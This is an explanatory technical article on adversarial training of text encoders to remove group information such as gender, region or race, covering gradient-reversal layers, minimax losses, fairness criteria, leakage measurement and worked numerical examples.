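# Adversarial pre-training of text encoders to remove group information: losses, training dynamics and failure modes

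## What is group information in a text encoder, and why remove it?

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that other programs use in place of the text. Search engines compare these vectors to find documents on the same subject, and classifiers use them to sort mail or score job applications. The vector usually contains more information than the task needs. Another program can often use it to predict the writer's gender, ethnicity or dialect, or the region a text comes from, even though nobody trained the encoder on those labels. This extra information is called group information. Adversarial removal methods try to remove it by training the encoder against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to predict the group from the vector, while the encoder learns to produce vectors on which the discriminator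 fails. Most of the founding experiments date from 2015 to 2022, and researchers now apply the same methods to vectors from large language models.

### From a sentence to a prediction

To encode the sentence "Maple syrup is a popular product that is used in many dishes," the text encoder BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table. In the smaller of BERT's two versions, twelve layers then revise each token's vector using all the others, so the vector for "product" comes to reflect that the product is maple syrup. After the last layer, the classification token's vector, which has 768 numbers, serves as the representation of the whole sentence, written Z. Some systems instead average the vectors of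 all the tokens, and this choice affects how much group information Z contains.

Making a prediction also requires an output layer, which multiplies Z by a table of weights to get one score per label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the task is to decide whether a sentence is about food, the output for the syrup sentence might be 0.9 for "food" and 0.1 for "other".

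The weights come from two rounds of training, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training needs no labels. BERT's procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask marker, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. If "syrup" is masked, the network has to predict it from "maple" and "dishes". Devlin and colleagues did this on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, adds the output layer, and adjusts all the weights on labelled examples of one task. It takes much less computation, at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU processor for any of their results.

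Encoders of this kind are still in everyday use. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists their uses as retrieving documents, filtering training data for larger models, and scoring model outputs during reinforcement learning. Masking is still the standard way to pre-train them, but on far more text than in 2018. Park and colleagues trained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that downstream performance levelled off after one or two trillion. Chatbots instead use decoders, which generate text, but a decoder's internal vectors can also serve as representations.

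Both rounds of training minimise cross-entropy loss. For one example, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and the training program averages it over many examples. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. A network with no information about the label can do no better than output each label's share of the data as its probability. With *K* equally common labels, this gives a loss of ln *K*, which is 0.69 for two labels and 3.09 for 22.

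### Measuring what the vector gives away

G is the group label, such as the writer's gender or region. The chance level is the best accuracy a guesser can expect without looking at the text. It equals the share of the largest group, which is 50% for two equally common groups and 20% for five.

Two kinds of classifier predict G from Z. The discriminator trains together with the encoder, and its results change the encoder's weights. An attacker is a new classifier trained on the encoder's representations after the encoder's weights are frozen. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used an attacker to test whether removal had worked. Leakage is the distance between the attacker's accuracy and chance, so an attacker with 64.5% accuracy on two balanced groups shows 14.5 points of leakage. Accuracy below chance also counts as leakage, because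 a two-way attacker that is right 40% of the time becomes 60% accurate if its answers are swapped.

A leakage figure depends on the attacker used to measure it, and a stronger attacker may recover more information. The figure also shows only that the information can be recovered. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats a standard warning from this literature that accurate recovery of an attribute does not establish that the model uses it when producing its output.

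### Country, gender and race without being asked

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tested whether a model's vectors identify a country when the text no longer names one. Their dataset had 4,334 short statements about food, customs and daily life in 22 countries. Roughly half came from an existing dataset of cultural facts, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to prefer lesser-known customs. For the test, a language model rewrote statements to remove country names, nationality adjectives and place names. The syrup sentence is an example from the rewriting instructions and originally had "in Canada" after "product".

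The researchers then ran the rewritten statements through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and trained a linear attacker to predict each statement's country from the resulting vectors. A linear attacker can only weight and add up the numbers in a vector. It scored 53.2 points of macro-F1, against 4.5 for random guessing. (For each country, F1 combines the share of the attacker's guesses of that country that were right with the share of that country's statements it identified. Macro-F1 is the average over all 22 countries.) The score stayed above 30 at every layer and tended to rise towards the later ones. In many of its errors, the attacker confused neighbouring or culturally related countries.

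The label is the country a statement is about, which may not be the writer's country, so the experiment is evidence about subject matter more than about style. GPT-4.1 also wrote its half of the statements to be distinctive, and ordinary prose would probably reveal the country less often. However, the highest achievable score was well below the maximum, because a statement such as "tea is popular" fits a dozen countries and the label set lists England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately. Given those limits, more than half of the maximum is a high score for a linear attacker.

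The signal does not depend on an obvious clue like maple syrup either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. It reports that the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places lie closer to words for American universities and cities. Individual words correlated with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45, although none of them states a location.

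Elazar and Goldberg's experiment is still the usual reference for traits of the writer. They trained small encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and they balanced the data so that the writer's group was unrelated to the task label. An attacker recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment encoder and 71.5% from the mention encoder. Accuracy was 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age, and chance was 50% in every case. "Race" here really means dialect, because an automatic method assigned the labels from the tweet's words and the author's location. They also tested DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji. Attackers on its vectors reached about 67% for gender and for age, and 84.7% for race, slightly above the 83.9% of a network they had trained to predict race directly. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026),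 in *Hidden Signals in Language*, also beat a naive baseline for the gender, country and age of Reddit commenters, though in communities they had picked for promising results.

Editing the text before encoding it removes only some of the group information. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, ran nine encoders over the biographies in 24,000 synthetic CVs. With names, pronouns and titles in place, an attacker given the vector and a few structured CV fields predicted gender at 96.9% to 99.5%. With those words deleted, it still reached 74.5% to 80.2%. Some of the remaining information can come from the text itself rather than the encoder. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female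 names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered word forms. A classifier using simple word counts could still separate the two sets, because the models had used different but equivalent neutral words in each.

### Removal for fair decisions

People want group information gone for three reasons, and a method can succeed by the standard of one and fail by another.

The first reason is fairness. An employer who scores CVs automatically may want the scores not to depend on gender, and the EU AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and imposes duties to mitigate bias. Leaving out the gender field does not remove the dependence. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to "redundant encodings", meaning other features that predict the group just as well. Success here means that the decisions are fair, and there are competing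 definitions of fairness.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each outcome at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The acceptance rate among suitable people must be the same in every group, and so must the acceptance rate among unsuitable people. Formally, parity makes the decision Ŷ independent of the group G, while equalized odds makes Ŷ independent of G given the true label Y. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two regions, and two classifiers, P and Q, screen them.

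| Region | Suitable | Unsuitable | P accepts (suitable + unsuitable) | Q accepts (suitable + unsuitable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 40 | 45 + 0 = 45 | 48 + 4 = 52 |
| South | 30 | 70 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 24 + 7 = 31 |

Classifier P satisfies demographic parity, with 45 acceptances in each region, but it does so by rejecting 15 suitable northerners and accepting 15 unsuitable southerners. Hardt and colleagues criticize parity for allowing this kind of result. Classifier Q satisfies equalized odds because it accepts 80% of the suitable and 10% of the unsuitable candidates in both regions. It fails parity because it accepts 52 northerners and 31 southerners. A classifier that made no mistakes would also fail parity, since it would accept 60 and 30. The main advantage of equalized odds is that it always permits the perfect classifier. However, it assumes that the label Y is correct, and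 in hiring that label is often a past human judgement. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn that such labels can carry the bias the employer wants to avoid.

Removing group information from a representation guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds. A representation Z is group-invariant when its distribution is the same for every group. Any classifier that uses only Z then satisfies demographic parity, because its decisions are a function of Z. Elazar and Goldberg also try to prove that equalized odds follows when the data are balanced, but their last step is wrong. They show that two acceptance rates have the same sum in each group, then treat the separate rates as equal. In a simple counterexample, half the applicants in each region are suitable, and Z is a single bit that matches suitability in the North and is a coin flip in the South. The bit equals 1 half the time in both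 regions, so no attacker can predict the region from it better than chance. But a classifier that accepts applicants whose bit is 1 will accept every suitable northerner and only half of the suitable southerners, which violates equalized odds.

The conflict is sharper when the regions differ in their share of suitable applicants. A region's acceptance rate is the true-positive rate times its suitable share, plus the false-positive rate times its unsuitable share. If both rates match across regions but the suitable shares differ, the acceptance rates can match only if the classifier accepts suitable and unsuitable applicants equally often. Perfect removal makes the acceptance rates match, so for the regions in the table it would rule out equalized odds for any useful classifier.

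### Removal for privacy and for transfer

Privacy is a different aim, because the harm occurs when somebody learns G, whether or not any decision follows. An organisation may restrict access to its documents but still store or share their vectors. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this risk using hospital notes given to a Llama model to summarise. The prompt contained no race field, but attackers could still predict which of five recorded race categories a patient belonged to. Their accuracy was about 32% from the average of the token vectors and about 23% from the last token's vector, against 20% by chance. Both figures stayed above chance when the prompt included an instruction to stay neutral about demographics. These accuracies are modest for any one patient, but they differ by vector, so a privacy claim has to specify exactly which vector is shared,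 and it has to hold against attackers that the designer never tried.

Chance may be the wrong baseline for privacy when the task label helps predict the group. In the table above, someone who knows only the label can guess North for suitable applicants and South for unsuitable ones, and be right for 130 of the 200, or 65%. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, distinguish what can be inferred from the label alone from what the vector adds. In their experiments, which used images rather than text, removal across the whole population left the sensitive attribute recoverable among images with the same task label.

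The third aim, transfer, is the oldest in this line of work and has the least to do with the people who wrote the text. For example, a company may have labelled reviews from one region and want its sentiment classifier to work in another, where it has only unlabelled reviews. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) argued in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that predictions should then rest on features that do not distinguish the training domain from the new one. Success is measured by accuracy in the new region, so leftover leakage does no harm if that accuracy rises. Elazar and Goldberg noted that text researchers with this aim had not directly measured what could still be recovered from their representations. Conversely, an encoder that gave every text the same vector would have zero leakage and perfect demographic parity but fail at transfer, because its classifier would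 be useless in both regions.

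## How does a discriminator push an encoder toward group-invariant features?

To keep the representation useful, adversarial training combines removing group information with learning a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. A third network, the task head, predicts the task label Y from Z and is usually a small classifier. Each training step updates the discriminator's weights to predict G better, and updates the encoder's weights to make the task head more accurate and the discriminator less accurate.

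### The minimax objective

Call the task head's cross-entropy loss L_task and the discriminator's L_disc. Training then looks for the solution of

min (encoder, task head) max (discriminator) [ L_task − λ · L_disc ]

The discriminator's loss, L_disc, is subtracted in the expression, so maximising the expression over the discriminator's weights lowers L_disc, while minimising it over the encoder's weights raises L_disc. The coefficient λ sets the weight of L_disc relative to the task loss.

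| Weights being updated | Direction for L_task | Direction for L_disc |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | down | up, with weight λ |
| Task head | down | no influence |
| Discriminator | no influence | down |

A saddle point is a setting of the weights from which neither side can improve by changing only its own. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, formulated this objective for image classifiers that had to work on a new kind of image, and Ganin and colleagues applied it to text a year later. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness. They add the negative of the discriminator's loss instead of subtracting the loss, which is equivalent. They also allow for a fourth network, a decoder that reconstructs the input from Z. The decoder keeps the representation informative when nobody knows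 the later task in advance.

The best accuracy a discriminator can achieve limits how unequal later decisions based on Z can be. Suppose northerners and southerners are equally common, and no classifier of a certain type can predict the region from Z with more than 64.5% accuracy. Then the acceptance rates of any classifier of that type can differ by at most 29 percentage points between the groups, for example 70% of northerners and 41% of southerners. If the gap were wider, reading "accept" as "North" would predict the region with more than 64.5% accuracy. Edwards and Storkey prove that the gap is at most 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the best achievable accuracy, so the gap is zero when *a* is 50%.

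Ganin and colleagues started from a related result for transfer between domains, which bounds a classifier's error in a new domain by the sum of its error in the training domain, a measure of how well classifiers can tell the domains apart, and terms that include the error of the best single classifier for both. Both arguments concern the best classifier of a given type, and a trained discriminator may fall short of it. The type must also include the task head, so a linear discriminator gives no guarantee about a task head with several layers.

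### One step with a gradient-reversal layer

Standard training software computes one loss and its gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Under the minimax objective, however, the encoder's weights must move along the gradient for one of the terms. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with the gradient-reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights.

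```
reverse(Z):
    forward pass:   return Z unchanged
    backward pass:  multiply the incoming gradient by -lambda

for each batch of texts X, task labels Y, group labels G:
    Z      = encoder(X)
    L_task = cross_entropy(task_head(Z), Y)
    L_disc = cross_entropy(discriminator(reverse(Z)), G)
    backpropagate L_task + L_disc
    move every weight a small step against its gradient
```

The discriminator sits after the gradient reversal layer, so its weights receive the ordinary gradient and only the encoder receives the reversed one. In the transfer setting, the texts from the new domain have no task labels, so L_task covers only the labelled texts.

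In the smallest case, the encoder and discriminator have one weight each. The input is 1 and the encoder weight is 0.5, so the encoder's output Z is 0.5. The discriminator multiplies Z by its weight, 2, to get a score of 1, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.731 for group 1. The true group is 1, so the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

In the backward pass, the gradient with respect to the score is the probability minus the correct label, 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Multiplying this by Z gives −0.134 for the discriminator weight. Multiplying it instead by the discriminator weight and the input gives −0.538 for the encoder weight. Both are negative, so increasing either weight would lower the loss. With λ = 1, the gradient reversal layer changes the encoder's gradient to +0.538. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 then lowers the encoder weight and slightly raises the discriminator weight.

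| | Before the step | After, with reversal | After, without reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight | 0.500 | 0.446 | 0.554 |
| Discriminator weight | 2.000 | 2.013 | 2.013 |
| Probability of the true group | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.753 |
| Discriminator loss | 0.313 | 0.342 | 0.284 |

The discriminator improved its weight but still ended up less accurate, because the encoder changed more. The last column shows that if a programmer forgets the gradient reversal layer, the encoder learns to reveal the group.

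A second text shows what this does to the groups. Let its input be −1 and its group 0. By symmetry its gradients are the same, so the average step is unchanged. Before the step, the two representations are 0.5 and −0.5. Afterwards they are 0.446 and −0.446, and the distance between the groups has shrunk from 1 to 0.892. If the encoder weight reached zero, both texts would have the same representation and no classifier could separate them. (The encoder would not necessarily stop there, which is one source of the method's instability.)

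The task loss can push the encoder weight in the opposite direction. Suppose L_task has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to this weight, so increasing the weight lowers the task loss. With λ = 1, the total gradient is −0.3 + 0.538 = 0.238, and the weight falls to 0.476. With λ = 0.5, the total is −0.3 + 0.269 = −0.031, and the weight rises slightly to 0.503. Below a λ of about 0.56, this encoder keeps the group information because it is useful for the task.

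### Alternating updates

Edwards and Storkey did not use the layer. They updated only the discriminator on one batch, and only the other networks on the next.

```
repeat:
    draw a batch; Z = encoder(X)
    L_disc = cross_entropy(discriminator(Z), G)
    update only the discriminator, to lower L_disc

    draw a new batch; Z = encoder(X)
    L_task = cross_entropy(task_head(Z), Y)
    L_disc = cross_entropy(discriminator(Z), G)
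    update only the encoder and task head,
        to lower L_task - lambda * L_disc
```

(The algorithm printed in their paper has the symbols for the two sets of weights swapped on the left of its update lines, so anyone copying it should follow the comments instead.)

For a single step, the two procedures are nearly identical. If the discriminator in the example is updated first, the encoder weight ends at 0.4461 instead of 0.4462. Alternation matters more because it lets the discriminator and encoder take different numbers of steps. Edwards and Storkey explain that this can help because the encoder's gradients become weak if the discriminator is too good and carry no useful information if it is too poor. In the example, a discriminator weight of 9.2 gives the true group a probability of 0.99 and shrinks the encoder's gradient from −0.538 to about −0.09. A discriminator weight of zero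 makes the gradient exactly zero. Edwards and Storkey therefore tried skipping the discriminator's update when its accuracy was above about 90%, and the encoder's update when the discriminator's accuracy was below about 60%. They report that this sometimes improved results.

In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), Xie, Dai and colleagues chose reversal over alternation. They granted that alternation gives more control over the balance, but cited earlier work that had found reversal easier to optimise. In an image-segmentation experiment in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), replacing a three-step alternating procedure with one reversal step gave the same performance, trained faster and left one fewer setting to tune. Reversal has remained common. For example, *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual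 Speaker Embeddings* (2026) uses it to train a voice encoder jointly with discriminators for gender, age and accent. Alternation is still better when the discriminator needs many steps for each step of the encoder.

### Why no single loss has these gradients

The first program computes the loss as L_task + L_disc, but the encoder descends L_task − λL_disc because of the gradient reversal layer. The layer's output equals its input, so its true derivative is 1, but the backward pass uses −λ instead. Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function" and define it by two equations that they describe as incompatible.

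No other function has exactly these gradients either. For any smooth function of two weights, *w* and *v*, the rate at which the gradient for *w* changes with *v* must equal the rate at which the gradient for *v* changes with *w*. For the discriminator's loss in the worked example, both rates are −0.072. Reversal flips the sign of the encoder's gradient but not the discriminator's, so the rates become +0.072 and −0.072, which no smooth function can have. The argument fails only if the discriminator's weights don't affect the encoder's gradient, in which case there is no adversarial training.

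Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Domain Adversarial Training*. They treat training as a game in which each of the three networks is a player minimizing its own loss, and show that the three updates together don't follow the gradient of any single function. They also point out that the minimax formula requires the encoder and task head to minimize their shared loss jointly, which is a stronger requirement than each minimizing it separately. In their counterexample, neither network can lower the shared loss from (0, 0) by changing only its own parameter, but changing both to reach (−1, 1) lowers it from 0 to −1.

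Because the encoder and discriminator have opposing objectives, no single loss curve shows whether training is working. A fall in L_task + L_disc can mean that the task head is improving, or that the discriminator is recovering more group information from the encoder's features. The opposing objectives also remove the usual reason to expect training to converge. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that their updates converge to a saddle point, but Acuna and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail unless the step size stays below a limit.

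The signs are also easy to get wrong. *ROMPAR* (2026), a study of speech recognition for accented Romanian, defines its total loss as the recognition loss minus weighted losses for age, dialect and gender. This is correct for the encoder, but minimising it over all the weights would train the discriminators to raise their own losses, and the encoder could then defeat them without removing any group information. A formula in Ganin and colleagues' paper has a similar error, because it subtracts the discriminator's loss and also passes Z through the reversal layer. Taken literally, the two sign changes cancel for the encoder, which would be trained to lower the discriminator's loss while the discriminator was trained to raise it. The update rules in the same paper are correct, as is the corresponding formula in the earlier paper.

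### Setting λ and raising it during training

A new discriminator starts with random weights, so its early gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 to 1 during training, using the formula

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10*p*)) − 1

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The encoder thus spends only a short time free of the discriminator's influence. They did not tune the schedule, and nothing in the theory requires this particular curve. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) used a simpler one after noisy reversed gradients had interfered with learning. It held λ at zero for a set number of steps and then raised it in a straight line to a constant. ROMPAR's formula gives each of its three attributes a λ that changes over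 time.

Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable, because papers apply λ in different places. Ganin and colleagues applied the rising λ only to the encoder and kept the discriminator's own weight at 1, so the discriminator learned at full speed from the start. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, working on CVs, multiply the discriminator's loss by λ and let the layer multiply by −1. The encoder receives the same gradient as in Ganin's method, but a λ of 0.1 also makes the discriminator's gradients ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, the discriminator would learn ten times more slowly. The widely used Adam optimiser mostly cancels this effect, because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) write a λ on both the layer and the loss in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment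 via Rationale Regularization*. If a program applied the same value of 0.5 in both places, the encoder's effective λ would be 0.25.

The useful range of λ also depends on the data. Talukdar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa encoder to classify social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful, while a discriminator predicted which of eight communities each post targeted. As λ rose from 0.1 to 1, macro-F1 stayed between 73.3 and 73.9 points, peaking at λ = 0.5, while the gap between communities in how well the model's explanations matched human ones halved from 0.048 to 0.024. That gap doesn't measure leakage, so the experiment is better evidence that a moderate λ preserves task performance than that it removes group information. Elazar and Goldberg tried values from 0.5 to 5 on tweets. Above 5, training on the main task became so unstable that accuracy never rose above chance (50%).

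### The first results

Ganin and colleagues tested adversarial training on text using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. For each of the twelve ordered pairs of product types, they trained a sentiment classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews of the first type and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of the second, then tested it on the second. The encoder was a single layer of 50 or 100 units that took word and word-pair features as input. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the same network without a discriminator on nine pairs, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. Average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. With richer input features from an existing method, it rose from 80.3% to 81.3%.

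The gains on images were far larger. In Ganin and Lempitsky's experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on digits blended into colour photographs rose from 57% to 81%. The method's early reputation came from results like this, and the review experiment was much weaker evidence for using it on text. But the method did change the review representations as intended. New linear classifiers distinguished product types less accurately when trained on these representations than on the original features.

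Edwards and Storkey tested their method on tables rather than text. In 45,222 census records, the task was to predict income above $50,000 and the group was gender. In about 100,000 hospital records, the task was to predict readmission and the group was race, reduced to two categories. They measured accuracy and the difference in the rate of positive predictions between groups, which demographic parity requires to be zero. Over most of the range of trade-offs between the two, their method did better than an earlier one that assigned people to clusters. Giving the discriminator's term more weight relative to the task reduced the gap, but only up to a point. In a separate test, they used a discriminator to remove printed names from photographs of faces without showing the network the same photograph with and without the name.

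### What the equilibrium result proves

Xie and colleagues asked what the minimax objective would produce if every network were ideal. In the first of two steps, they fixed the encoder and found the best discriminator. If 70% of the texts that share a representation come from the North, cross-entropy is lowest when the discriminator outputs 0.7 for North. The best discriminator outputs the true share of each group for every representation, and the best task head does the same for labels.

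The second step puts these ideal classifiers back into the objective. The discriminator's average loss is then the conditional entropy H(G|Z), the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing Z. For the 70% case it is 0.61. The encoder's problem becomes

minimise H(Y|Z) − λ · H(G|Z)

With two equally common groups, the second entropy is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. It reaches that value only if every representation is equally common in both groups, which means that Z is group-invariant. So with an ideal discriminator, the objective rewards group invariance.

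Xie and colleagues then distinguish two cases. If the group and the task label are related, the two terms conflict and λ sets the trade-off. If they are unrelated, Xie and colleagues argue that the encoder can reach the best value of both terms at once, for any λ. This holds only if the text is equally informative about the task in every group. In the earlier example, the bit matches suitability in the North and is a coin flip in the South. Half the applicants in each region are suitable, so suitability and region are unrelated. But to reach the lowest possible task loss, 0.35, Z must show whether the bit is reliable, which reveals the region. The lowest loss a group-invariant Z can reach is 0.56. Removing group information can therefore increase the task loss even on perfectly balanced data.

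The proof assumes networks that can represent any function, a discriminator that is optimal for every encoder, and access to the true data distribution rather than a finite sample. It identifies the best solution but does not show that gradient steps reach it. The encoder also takes the group label as an extra input. In the translation experiment, this meant a separate encoder for each source language, which is easy to arrange because the language of a sentence is known. To use such an encoder with gender or ethnicity as the group, an employer would have to record that attribute for every applicant. The encoders of Ganin and of Edwards and Storkey need group labels only during training.

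The translation experiment also shows that results depend on the discriminator. The system translated French and German into English, and the discriminator had to identify the source language. The full system scored 36.1 for French and 28.1 for German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the discriminator, it scored 35.3 and 27.6. A recurrent discriminator, which reads the encoder's output word by word, worked, but simpler feedforward ones did not.

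On three tables of personal data, Xie and colleagues also trained an attacker that did about as well as always guessing the most common group. But the attacker was a logistic regression, a weaker model than the three-layer discriminator used in training, so the test was easy to pass. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), a follow-up to Edwards and Storkey's work, warns that a representation trained against a weak discriminator may still reveal the group to a stronger one.

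## What do the different discriminator losses measure?

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for a discriminator. If the discriminator is ideal, this loss measures how much information the representation carries about the group, but a real discriminator can miss some or all of that information. Researchers have therefore tried other losses for the encoder and the discriminator. Some also give the discriminator the task label, which changes the kind of fairness they are training for.

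### Cross-entropy and mutual information

As Xie and colleagues showed, the best possible discriminator outputs P(G|Z), the true share of each group among texts with a given representation, and its average loss is H(G|Z). Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, connect this loss to mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about G:

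I(G;Z) = H(G) − H(G|Z)

H(G) is the loss from predicting the group using only how common each group is. The data determine H(G), so an encoder that raises H(G|Z) lowers the mutual information between G and Z by the same amount. The mutual information is zero exactly when Z is group-invariant.

Suppose Z is a bit that is 0 or 1 equally often, and northerners write 70% of the texts with a 1 and 30% of the texts with a 0. The best discriminator has a loss of 0.611 and the guesser 0.693, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.082.

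For two equally common groups, mutual information is the same thing as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of Z. By Bayes' rule, P(G|Z)/P(G) equals P(Z|G)/P(Z), so I(G;Z) is the average of ln[P(Z|G)/P(Z)]. With equal groups, P(Z) is the midpoint M of the two distributions, and the average splits into

½ KL(P_North ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_South ‖ M)

which is the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Here KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/M) over draws from P. The sum is zero for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that never overlap. For the bit, both KL terms are 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082, which matches the first calculation.

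Groups can be treated very differently even when I(G;Z) is small. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues prove in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) that I(G;Z) limits the gap in acceptance rates for every classifier that uses only Z. For two groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version of this limit, √(2 × I(G;Z)). If the best possible discriminator has a loss of 0.683, only 0.01 below chance, the gap can still be 14 percentage points. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on Gupta's bound to give encoders a fairness guarantee that holds with high probability.

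When the groups are unequal, the baseline loss is H(G), which is 0.325 for a 90/10 split. A discriminator loss of 0.4 on such data is worse than guessing from the group shares, even though it is well below 0.693, the baseline for two equal groups.

Squared error, which suits numerical attributes such as age, captures less of the dependence between Z and the attribute than cross-entropy does. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) points out that squared error can reach its maximum while the representation still depends on the attribute. Suppose one representation comes only from 40-year-olds, and another from equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds. The guess with the lowest squared error is 40 in both cases, so the discriminator gains nothing from Z, even though Z reveals whether the writer is 40.

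### Why chance-level loss does not prove independence

A real discriminator outputs probabilities q(G|Z) that may differ from the true ones. Its average loss is

L_disc = H(G|Z) + average of KL(P(G|Z) ‖ q(G|Z))

The KL term is never negative, so I(G;Z) is at least H(G) − L_disc. If a discriminator beats chance, Z must contain at least that much group information. Z may still contain a lot of group information when the discriminator performs at chance, because the KL term may be large.

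For example, let Z consist of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The two numbers are equal in northern texts and different in southern ones. The best linear discriminator outputs 0.5 for every text, so its loss is 0.693. But the product of the two numbers always identifies the region, so the mutual information between Z and region is also 0.693, the maximum for two groups. The best linear discriminator's weights are all zero, so the encoder receives no gradient from it.

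Adversarial training thus lowers a lower bound on the mutual information, and this bound can fall while the mutual information stays the same. For this reason, *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2020) minimises an upper bound instead. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) derives another upper bound, but warns that it may not hold strictly when a network estimates one of its terms. Moyer and colleagues derive their upper bound using a decoder that reconstructs the input from Z and G together. They penalise all the information that Z carries about the input, but the encoder can drop group information without making reconstruction harder because the decoder already has G.

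Moyer and colleagues also suggest training the discriminator for longer, which brings its loss closer to H(G|Z). This makes the measurement more accurate but can leave the encoder with almost no gradient.

### Four losses for the encoder

The encoder's loss does not have to be the negative of the discriminator's. Let *p* be the probability that a two-group discriminator gives to a text's true group, and let *s* be the score behind it, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). The encoder can minimise any of these losses:

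| Encoder's loss | Formula | Gradient for *s* | At *p* = 0.99 | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | ln *p* | 1 − *p* | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels | −ln(1 − *p*) | *p* | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Uniform target | −½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*) | *p* − ½ | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Negative entropy | *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

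A positive gradient means the encoder lowers *s*, which makes the true group look less likely. The gradient-reversal layer produces the reversed cross-entropy loss. With flipped labels, the encoder trains as if each text belonged to the other group. The uniform target, also called a confusion loss, trains the encoder to make the discriminator's group probabilities equal. The entropy loss does the same, but its gradient is about ten times smaller when the discriminator is confident.

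The earlier one-weight example, with the discriminator weight at 9.2, shows the effect of these differences. The encoder weight starts at 0.5, and its gradient is the table's value at *p* = 0.99 times 9.2. With λ = 1, one step of size 0.1 gives:

| Encoder's loss | Encoder weight after the step | Probability of the true group |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | 0.491 | 0.989 |
| Flipped labels | −0.411 | 0.022 |
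| Uniform target | 0.049 | 0.611 |
| Negative entropy | 0.458 | 0.985 |

Reversed cross-entropy barely moves the encoder, although this text reveals its group almost completely. Flipped labels move the encoder too far. The mirror-image text from the other group moves from −0.5 to 0.411, so the two groups have swapped sides. The discriminator is now wrong about both texts with 98% confidence, but reversing its answers gives the correct group every time, so the mutual information is still 0.693.

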